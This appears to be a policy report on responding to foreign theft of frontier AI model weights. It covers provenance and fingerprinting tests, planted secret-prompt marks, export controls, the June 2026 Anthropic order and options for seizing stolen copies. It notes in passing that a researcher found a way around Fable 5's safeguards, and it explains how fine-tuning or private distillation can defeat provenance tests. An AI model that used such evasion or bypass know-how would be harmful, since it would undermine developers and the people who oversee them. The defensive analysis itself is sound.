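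The advisory says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, even though OpenAI lets anyone download that model's weights. The date may be a mistake, because DeepSeek was still updating its V3 model in late 2025. Neither problem disproves the main accusation, but a government accused of stealing weights would use any such mistake to discredit the rest.

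The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. If the agencies used "likely" in its standard intelligence sense, they saw a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know about the campaigns.

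US agencies have been firmer about who is behind ordinary hacking. In October 2026, the FBI, CISA, NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners in several other countries linked hackers to the Chinese government in the title of *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*. They also named a company, Integrity Technology Group, that had enabled the hackers. An accusation about stolen weights would need to be at least this firm to justify sanctions or other penalties against a government.

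China rejected the September advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). In the quoted remarks, she did not address the lists of models and methods. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment.

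### Recognising the model

Suppose that six months after the theft, a foreign company releases a surprisingly good model, and the developer suspects it is the stolen one under a new name. How well the developer can test this depends on whether the company has published the weights or only lets people query the model through a website.

#### If the developer can get the files

If the company published the stolen files unchanged, their checksums (short codes calculated from each file's contents) would match those of the developer's originals. Changing even one weight in a file would change its checksum, and a thief would probably change many through further training (fine-tuning). The developer would then need a test that recognises the altered model.

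In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) propose a method that compares two sets of weights directly. A typical language model is a stack of blocks. Each block takes a list of d numbers, calculates a correction and adds it to the list. In a simple block, one table of weights, W_in, expands the list, and another, W_out, shrinks it back to d numbers. Multiplying the tables gives a square table, M = W_out W_in.

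Part of M is no use for identifying a model, because training produces a similar pattern along the diagonal even in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove the average of the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The researchers compare the remaining pattern, R, across the two models' blocks and average the similarities. A score near 1 suggests that the models share an ancestor, and one near 0 suggests that different companies trained them from scratch.

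The test also works if a thief disguises the weights by shuffling the units inside each block, which makes the weights look different without changing the model's answers. Shuffling the rows of W_in requires the same shuffle of the columns of W_out, and the two shuffles cancel out when the matrices are multiplied, so M and the score stay the same.

Thakur and Khoury tested 45 pairs of small language models with about 30 million parameters each. In 21 pairs, one model descended from the other by further training, rounding the weights or removing some of them. The other 24 pairs were unrelated or linked only by distillation. The method scored every descendant higher than every model in those 24 pairs. It also correctly sorted ten public models with the same structure as Meta's Llama 2 into three descendants and seven others.

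These results are excellent, but the example's model is more than 30,000 times larger than the small ones. The test's guarantee against false alarms is also weaker than the results suggest. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than every score from a set of independent models. With n independent models, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 1/(n + 1), so with seven the guaranteed limit is only one in eight. A score near 1 would be much stronger evidence than that limit implies.

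Both models must have the same number of blocks and the same width. A frontier developer may struggle to find independent models of the same shape for calibration, though an exact match with its unpublished design would itself be suspicious. *modelDNA* (2026) counted at least ten recent papers with signals that survive further training and other changes. Its tool is designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match, which is also the right priority for a government about to accuse another state.

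#### If the developer can only ask questions

Even if a company keeps its model's weights private, the developer could compare the answers the company gives customers with those from the developer's own model. But two unrelated models may give similar answers because they were trained on similar text.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by adding unrelated control models. The tester gives every model the same prompts and checks whether the suspect resembles the developer's model significantly more than the controls do. The method also corrects for running many comparisons, which would otherwise produce more false alarms. But good controls are hard to choose. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a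 model and its descendant.

Kuditipudi and colleagues instead used the order of a model's training text. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. If the developer shuffled its training data, the order is random, and an unrelated model should show no trace of it. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to passages from the developer's training data, then checks whether passages used later in the developer's training tend to score higher.

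Researchers tried this method on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from public ones, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, unrelated models would produce such a strong result by chance at most about once in 100 million tests. The three weakest results came from small models that further training had badly damaged. A thief could therefore escape detection through such training, but would have a worse model.

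The trace also survived much heavier training. In one model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the stretch being tested, the probability of getting such a result by chance was still below one in 10,000. The researchers needed 256 million tokens of queries to show this. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, those queries would cost about $1,300, which the developer could easily afford. The foreign company might notice the unusual queries and block them, so the developer might have to spread them over many accounts.

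The test is easiest when the service reveals the probability its model assigns to each token, though the researchers also got strong results by estimating these probabilities from the service's text. Output probabilities can carry another signature. In its last step, a language model uses a fixed table of weights to turn a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 16,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the possible lists of scores fill only a 16,000-dimensional slice of a 200,000-dimensional space. The table determines the slice, so a suspect model whose scores fall in the same slice as the developer's model probably uses the same table. Further training can shift the slice, and a service that returns only text reveals very little of it.

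The developer may have only text that someone else generated, such as a batch of propaganda posts. To test such text, Kuditipudi and colleagues retrained copies of a model on the last part of its data in a different order, then checked whether the original assigned the text a higher probability than the copies did. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the typical probability of getting such a result by chance was about one in 700. Repeating the last 1% of training would cost about $3 million per copy for a model that cost $300 million to train. But in experiments with tiny models, the test failed after the suspect model was fine-tuned on documents equal to 1% of its original training data.

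#### If the developer planted a mark

A developer can make its model easier to recognize by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. If a suspect service gives that response to the prompt, it is probably running the model or a version derived from it.

*DNF* (2026) tested such marks on Mistral, Llama 3 and Falcon 3. Before any further training, the secret prompts triggered the secret response every time. After training on one common dataset, they triggered it 62% to 76% of the time, and after training on another, 86% to 91%. Unrelated models never gave the secret response. In a marked model, only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered it.

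A developer could compensate for the failures by planting several marks. If each of five worked 62% of the time, independently of the others, all five would fail less than 1% of the time. The marks might not be independent, though, because the same training could erase several at once.

The developer has to plant the marks before the theft and store the secret prompts separately from the weights, because an intruder who stole both could train the model to stop giving the marked responses. Some companies also mark their models' text by slightly adjusting how the serving software chooses words, but this would not help against a thief who used different software.

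#### Convincing other people

The developer might be certain that a foreign model was a copy of its own and still struggle to prove it in public. It can't publish its weights for comparison, and if it publishes a secret prompt, the thief learns what to remove. A trusted laboratory could run the tests privately and report the results. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer instead reveal the training order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others can repeat the test.

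To prepare for these tests, the developer should also securely store a record of the order in which it used its training data, along with a few earlier versions of the model, before any theft occurs. Otherwise an intruder or a routine clean-up of old files could destroy the material needed for the tests.

### Where the tests stop working

If a foreign intelligence service runs the model only for its own analysts, none of these tests is possible, and the US government would have to rely on spies, intercepted communications or access to the foreign network. Even a confession from the hacker would not establish who is running the model now, because the service might have since given copies to the army or to companies.

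If hackers used the stolen model to write malware or deceptive emails, investigators could still collect the text and compare it with the developer's model. They would need enough text, and the comparison might fail if the hackers had rewritten the text or fine-tuned the model first. A match would show which model the hackers used, but not where they were running it.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is harder to trace. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can often identify the "teacher" model that supplied the answers. The method requires an earlier version of the suspect model. For each possible teacher, researchers measure how much more probability the later version assigns to that teacher's answers than the earlier version does. The teacher with the largest increase is the likely source.

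The researchers tested 19 small models that they had distilled themselves and picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Comparing the final models' probabilities without an earlier version usually failed, so a foreign company could undermine the test by never releasing its earlier versions. The experiments used only one teacher per model, whereas the September advisory accuses several companies of learning from many teachers.

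A thief could exploit this uncertainty by distilling the stolen model in private and releasing only the result. The new model would have different weights, so a direct comparison should find no match. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored close to zero, as unrelated models did. Tests on the new model's answers might identify the model it was distilled from, but could not show whether the company had queried that model through fraudulent accounts or run a stolen copy on its own machines. Even the training-order test has this weakness in principle, because a model that learned from the answers of the developer's model is not fully independent of the developer's training.

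The developer's logs could help distinguish theft from distillation. Distillation through accounts requires a great many requests, and the developer would have a record of them even if the company had spread them over thousands of accounts. If the new model showed strong signs of learning from the developer's model but the logs contained no matching requests, theft would become more plausible. It would be more plausible still if the developer had never made its model available to customers, although investigators would first have to rule out distillation from a released model that gives very similar answers.

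## What could the Commerce Department do with export controls?

The Commerce Department could act within hours of learning about the theft in the example, without waiting for an indictment or a public attribution. In June 2026 a single letter from the department led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models worldwide. But the department can't make a foreign intelligence service return the weights, and its export rules no longer list model weights as a controlled item. Its powers would mostly affect companies that might later sell to the thief, host the stolen copy or pay to use it.

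### How export controls work

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover most goods, software and technology in the United States, as well as American items that have left the country. Exporters can send most of these items to most places without a licence. Whether they need one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

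Sensitive items have their own entries on a control list. An item without an entry generally needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or is meant for a restricted use. Restricted uses include work for military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and some other countries.

Export controls can apply even when technology stays inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, called a "deemed export," unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

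BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter is confidential and takes effect at once, without the public comment period that often precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip exporters about particular Chinese customers and has often followed them with public restrictions.

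Finally, BIS keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. American companies need a licence to send a listed organisation almost anything the regulations cover, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote whom to add. It needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, which is much less evidence than a jury would need to convict.

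### The weights entry that nobody enforced

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York later used in their reporting laws. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the entry exempted weights that were already "published".

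The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* adds that the rule gave American cloud companies a new warning sign: a foreign company's American subsidiary asking them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to start complying until May 15, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies to judge the risk for themselves, as the law firm Pillsbury put it.

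BIS formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026, in a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule adds controls on chips and data centres but none on weights, so nothing has replaced the entry. The regulations presumably still cover a closed model's weights as an unlisted item, but a transfer needs a licence only if the destination, recipient or use requires one.

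### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12, 2026 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

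Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might be diverted to military intelligence agencies in countries of concern. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he saw such a risk in China, Russia and elsewhere. But he applied the order to every foreign person,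 which Mayer Brown called "without precedent".

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method made a cyber weapon operable. But Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other companies' models could also find.

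On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies.

At a House budget hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said BIS had evaluated the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

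On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and fix security risks, DW reported. Both models were available again on July 1.

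No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to have it vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 act, but it dropped the case once access returned. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore try a similar order again. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

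The department's speed would be very useful after a theft, but a second letter like this one would probably be a mistake. It would not affect the stolen copy, and it could lock foreign engineers out of the developer's systems while the company needed them to find the intruder. Rozenshtein raised a similar worry in June about the researchers who would have to fix Fable 5.

### Why weights fit the law better than access does

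Lutnick's order depended on the idea that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. BIS had long taken the opposite view of cloud software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use as an export when the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that authority.

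The department's best argument is probably that the model's answers could count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign user, that answer might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the June letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone make.

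The department could also argue that access lets foreigners copy the model through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Overall, the order's legal basis looks weak. BIS took a safer route in November, when it attached its new restrictions on remote computing to the chips, which are plainly exportable goods.

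Most of this argument does not apply to stolen weights. Reddie described what crossed borders in the June case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", but in the example, two terabytes of files left the country and the thief now has them. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

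If a court decided that weights were a finished program rather than technology, giving them to a foreigner inside the United States might not count as a deemed export, though sending them abroad would still be an export. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether weights are speech. A First Amendment claim could be a serious obstacle if BIS tried to stop a developer from publishing its own model, but it would be much less help to someone who had stolen one.

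### Is the theft itself an illegal export?

The theft is an export, and the intruder is the exporter, because the intruder sent the weights abroad. There is a precedent under the separate law on military exports. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers in China steal files on military aircraft from Boeing and other American companies. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to break into computers and to export military data without a licence, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

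However, unlisted weights often don't need a licence, while military data always does. In the example, whether the export was illegal depends on which foreign service broke in. The regulations define a military intelligence agency as one that belongs to the armed forces, so if the service is part of the Chinese or Russian armed forces, the military-intelligence provision applies and the export was illegal. A civilian spy service, such as China's Ministry of State Security, might fall outside the definition unless it was collecting the model for the army. If a criminal gang in a friendly country took the weights, there might be no export violation.

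The old export control entry for model weights would have made this much simpler, because sending a covered model to any rival state without a licence would have broken the rules, no matter who received it there.

A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 can bring up to 20 years in prison, more than the 15-year maximum for economic espionage. But prosecutors would have just as much trouble getting a foreign intelligence officer into court under either law. An export violation would matter more for its effect on anyone who later handled the stolen weights.

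#### Could BIS punish the developer?

BIS can fine a company even for an unintentional export violation. The maximum fine per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A developer whose weights were stolen from an engineer's unprotected laptop might therefore expect a fine.

The developer probably wouldn't be penalized for the theft, because it did not send the weights anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, so leaving files where a foreigner could take them does not seem to be a violation in itself. The developer would be at greater risk of a penalty if the thief were a foreign employee or contractor with whom it had shared the weights without a required licence. Developers rarely need such a licence as long as weights are not on the Commerce Control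 List.

BIS could change this by requiring a licence before a developer shared its weights with foreign staff or overseas data centres, and making a security standard a condition of the licence. A developer that ignored the standard would be breaking the law before any theft. This would be an awkward way to regulate security, since it would cover only weights that a developer shared with foreigners and would make foreign researchers harder to employ. It could also give a developer another reason to hide a theft, although BIS usually reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations.

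### What BIS could do about the copy

BIS's General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying, selling, storing, using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. BIS has already used this rule to warn companies about AI hardware. In May 2025, the agency said that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating export controls and could bring fines or imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

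A similar warning about stolen weights would work only if the original export was illegal, which is uncertain while weights are not on the control list, and if companies knew that a particular foreign model was the stolen one. BIS would therefore have to name the model publicly. To do that, the government would need convincing results from tests such as those that compare weights or look for traces of the order of the training data.

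BIS could avoid the first problem by listing the model after the theft. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. A listing would apply to later transfers of the copy, even between two companies abroad, because the weights are still an American item, but it would not make the original theft illegal retroactively. A public listing would bind everyone, whereas an "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it.

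The thief could weaken all of these measures by posting the weights online. The regulations don't cover technology available to the public without restrictions, and it is unsettled whether a thief's upload would count. BIS would surely argue that a thief can't publish someone else's secret, but a judge might decide that the exception, as written, depends only on whether the public can get the files.

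#### Hosts

American cloud companies would be the easiest for BIS to reach. The dispute over internet access hardly affects them, because a company hosting the stolen model has the files on its own machines. BIS could send letters to the largest providers the day it identified the copy, and they would almost certainly obey.

Foreign hosts have less to fear from American courts but often depend on American chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. This applies even if the data centre took on those customers after buying the chips. The department threatens to put foreigners who help evade the rule on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote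 Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

But the threshold is too high to stop a small operation. BIS set it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The model in the example would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s and run comfortably on 32. The rule could therefore apply to a company that served the stolen model to millions of people, but not to one that ran a few copies for selected clients.

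#### The receiver

BIS could put whoever received the weights on the Entity List without proving a crime in court. This would do little to an intelligence service, which presumably uses front companies for any American goods it buys. It could hurt an AI company more, though perhaps not much more. Zhipu, now Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025, but in June 2026 it still released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* counted among Chinese models comparable to the ones Lutnick had restricted.

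A listed company can also try to buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended each listing to companies at least half owned by a listed organisation, but it then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The rule is due to return on November 10, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

| Who has or uses the copy | BIS's main tool | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
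| Foreign intelligence service | Entity List | Very little |
| Foreign AI company | Entity List | Higher costs and fewer suppliers, if it isn't already on the list |
| American cloud company | "Is informed" letter or a ban on dealing in the copy | Hosting ends within days |
| Foreign cloud company | Data centre licences; threat of the Entity List | Strong if it needs American chips and the operation is large |
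| Customers who use the model online | Public warning | Puts off large international companies; legally uncertain for everyone else |

The last row is uncertain because of BIS's own opinions on cloud software. A German company that sends questions to a model in Shanghai never receives the weights. To punish that company for "using" a stolen item, BIS would need something close to the broad view of access that Lutnick took in June.

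### Can rules restrain a thief?

Export controls depend on people obeying them, and someone who has broken into an AI company will not apply for a licence. Enforcement is also hard when there is nothing physical to inspect. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that BIS normally checks on exports by tracking serial numbers and visiting the sites where goods are stored. The institute was writing about models that people use online, but a stolen file is just as hard to track, because it has no serial number and the thief can copy it in minutes.

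The usual reply is that BIS can put pressure on the people a thief needs, even if it can't control the thief. Khawam similarly argues that controls on open-weight models can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. For a stolen model, those chokepoints would be the companies that supply chips, rent out computing power or buy the model's services.

How well this response works depends on what the thief wants to do with the weights. Suppose the intelligence service in the example gives them to a domestic AI company, which releases the model under a new name and offers it to banks in Europe and the Gulf. Those banks use American software and have American clients, so many would drop the model after a BIS warning. The company would also struggle to rent American chips abroad to run a large service. It could keep its domestic customers, but the theft would be worth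 much less.

If the service keeps the model for its own analysts and hackers, it doesn't need foreign customers or a commercial host, and it could run a copy on a few dozen chips. BIS could do almost nothing about this except support wider limits on chip sales. The objection is therefore mostly wrong about a commercial thief, but it is right about a service like this, which is the most dangerous kind of thief.

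BIS's past cases support this. The hard-drive maker Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling to Huawei without licences. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Both are American-run companies with a lot to lose in the United States. The cases were also slow, since Seagate's sales had ended in 2021 and some of Cadence's dated back to 2015. After a theft of weights, BIS would have to rely mostly on warnings, because the model would be obsolete before BIS finished a case like these.

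### Does BIS have the people, and permission?

BIS is small for an agency that polices American technology worldwide. It had roughly 600 employees in 2025, and only some of them investigate violations. In 2023 one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which smugglers move AI chips to China. S&P Global reported that BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. New agents would help it watch foreign data centres, though they would need time to learn to recognise a stolen model. BIS would still depend on the developer and the intelligence agencies to identify the copy.

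As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cited. The gap began around the time of the trade truce with China, so it may reflect a choice by the White House rather than a shortage of staff.

BIS may have little say in that choice. Lutnick signed the June letter himself, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the thief in the example were Chinese, BIS could have the paperwork for a listing ready within days and then wait months for the president to decide whether the listing was worth risking the truce.

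## Could the stolen copies be recovered or destroyed?

Export controls can make a stolen model harder to sell or run at scale, but they don't take it away from the thief. That would require destroying every copy outside the developer's control. The developer still has its own weights, so recovering one stolen copy achieves nothing if the thief keeps another.

American agencies might be able to recover or destroy the stolen weights while they were still on one rented server in the United States. Once a foreign intelligence service had them on its own network, the agencies might delete some copies but could not know whether any remained. This is why *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) says that weights cannot be "unreleased". Encryption can make a stolen file useless, but only if the developer encrypts the weights before the theft and the thief never gets the key.

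### Why one surviving copy is enough

Suppose the government knows of ten copies and has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fifty copies, it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all fifty, the government would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

In practice, the chances of deleting each copy would be linked. If all the copies were on one network with the same flaw, a single tool might delete all of them or none, and the chance of deleting them all could be close to the 95% chance for a single copy, however many there were. But the first deletion could warn the thief. If that cut the chance of deleting each of the other nine copies to 80%, the chance of deleting all ten would fall to about 13%.

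The sum also depends on knowing how many copies exist. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a drive kept in a safe sends no network traffic for an intelligence agency to detect. A network search for files with the right checksum would miss any copy whose weights the thief had fine-tuned or rounded to save space.

It is also hard to check whether a thief who appears to cooperate has really done so. The law firm Finnegan (2020) describes a lawsuit by the Ruby Slipper Café, which accused a former employee of using its trade secrets to start a competing restaurant. A court ordered the defendants to return the secrets, and they certified that they had complied. About a year and a half later, the café learned that they had kept the material and were still using it.

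### Searches and seizures

Foreign hackers often rent American servers, partly because traffic to them looks ordinary. The intruder in the example might first send the weights to a rented server in Virginia and later move them to a server in their home country. The US government would need very different means to destroy the copy in each place.

| Means | Legal basis | On the server in Virginia | On the foreign state's network |
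|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Federal criminal procedure | Good chance, if agents arrive before the thief forwards the files | No legal force |
| Civil seizure | Defend Trade Secrets Act | Possible, but probably too slow | No legal force |
| Remote deletion under a warrant | Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure | Possible, but going through the hosting company is easier | No legal force |
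| Military or intelligence operation | The president's powers and several statutes | Not the right tool inside the country | Might delete some copies |
| Ransom or negotiated return | No special law; sanctions may forbid payment | Nobody could check for other copies | Nobody could check for other copies |

A search warrant is the best of these options if the server is in Virginia. A judge can sign one within hours, and federal law lets agents require the hosting company to preserve the data in the meantime. The company should disconnect the server first so that the thief can't wipe it or copy more from it. Agents can then copy the disks as evidence, and a court can later order the destruction of the stolen files.

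The thief can forward the weights about as fast as they arrived, and in the example the developer doesn't notice the theft for three weeks. By then, agents would probably find an empty server, or a leftover copy of files that had already gone abroad. They could still learn from the server's records where the weights went next.

The developer could also go to court itself. The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* lets a company ask a federal judge, without warning the other side, to order the seizure of property to stop a trade secret from spreading. The judge can agree only in "extraordinary circumstances". The company must show, among other things, that the target would evade an ordinary court order, would hide or move the files if warned, and has "actual possession" of the secret. Federal officers carry out the seizure without the company's staff, although an independent technical expert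 may help them. The court then keeps any seized drive off the internet until a hearing, normally held within seven days.

A rented server fits these conditions badly because the thief took the secret, but an innocent hosting company has the disks. A judge might accept that a customer possesses the files stored there, but the developer would probably do better to ask for an ordinary emergency order requiring the host to preserve the files and cut off access. Finnegan found that courts had ordered Microsoft, Dropbox and Google to preserve data linked to defendants' accounts.

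Courts have rarely used the seizure power. In its first four years, by Finnegan's count, companies requested fewer than 20 seizures and judges granted about half. One order took a day and another three weeks, not counting the time lawyers spent writing the application. Finnegan concluded that seizures "do not seem apt for stopping the fleeing thief". Companies have filed more than 9,500 cases under the act in ten years, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026). But *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value Of Ex Parte Seizure Filings* (Pulido, Mitchell and Rieder, 2026) still describes seizure as "sparingly sought and rarely granted".

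A civil seizure order would be more useful against an employee who had taken the weights home. In a 2016 case in New York, an employee downloaded his firm's secrets to his own computer and told the firm he had deleted them, much as Linwei Ding later told Google. The firm examined the computer and found the files, which had been renamed. The court then ordered a seizure to copy the files and delete them from his computer. Even in a case like this, a criminal warrant would usually be faster.

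Like the criminal trade secret laws, the act can apply to a thief abroad who took files from American machines. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld an order against DMARC Advisor BV, a foreign company that had misused data stored on American servers. A similar order could matter to a foreign AI company with American customers. It would not give US marshals access to a data centre in Beijing or Moscow, and foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits in American courts.

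### Deleting files by remote control

The FBI has deleted files from thousands of privately owned computers without visiting them or asking their owners first. A 2016 amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge approve remote searches across the country when hackers have damaged computers in at least five federal court districts, or when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location.

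In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers to install "web shells", small programs that let them control the servers remotely. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds remained. The Justice Department (2021) got a court's permission to remove the ones that one hacking group had left. FBI agents sent a command through each shell that made the server delete only that shell, which they identified by its unique file path. They didn't fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other tools the hackers might have installed. The FBI said it had removed the shells from "as many systems as it was able to", so it may have missed some.

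The second, larger operation targeted PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to infect computers around the world. French police took control of the server that the hackers used to send PlugX commands, and Courthouse News reports that the program had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested that command and then used it under nine warrants between August 2024 and January 3, 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Justice Department.

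Both operations deleted hackers' tools from victims' machines, and agents could do this remotely because the tools were built to accept commands over the internet. Stolen weights would be a data file on the thieves' own machines, with no built-in way to receive commands. To delete the file remotely, the FBI would need another way into the computer that held it, and it would have to deal with an owner who wanted to keep the file.

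The method could still help in the unusual case where the thief had hidden pieces of the weights on hundreds of hacked American computers. Agents might then be able to use the thief's own control program to delete those pieces. For the copy on the server in Virginia, going to the hosting company would be simpler. An American warrant has no force on the foreign network, but police in a friendly country can act under their own laws, as they did in the PlugX case.

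If the developer itself broke into the thief's server to delete the weights, it would usually be committing a crime under the same intrusion law that the thief broke. That law has an exception for authorised operations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not for victims.

### Operations against servers abroad

The military's Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies can break into foreign computers without a warrant. Under a 2018 law, secret military operations in cyberspace count as a traditional military activity, so they don't need the written presidential finding that CIA covert actions require. The same law authorises the military to disrupt Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks on the United States. A single theft might not amount to a campaign, but the president could probably rely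 on other powers.

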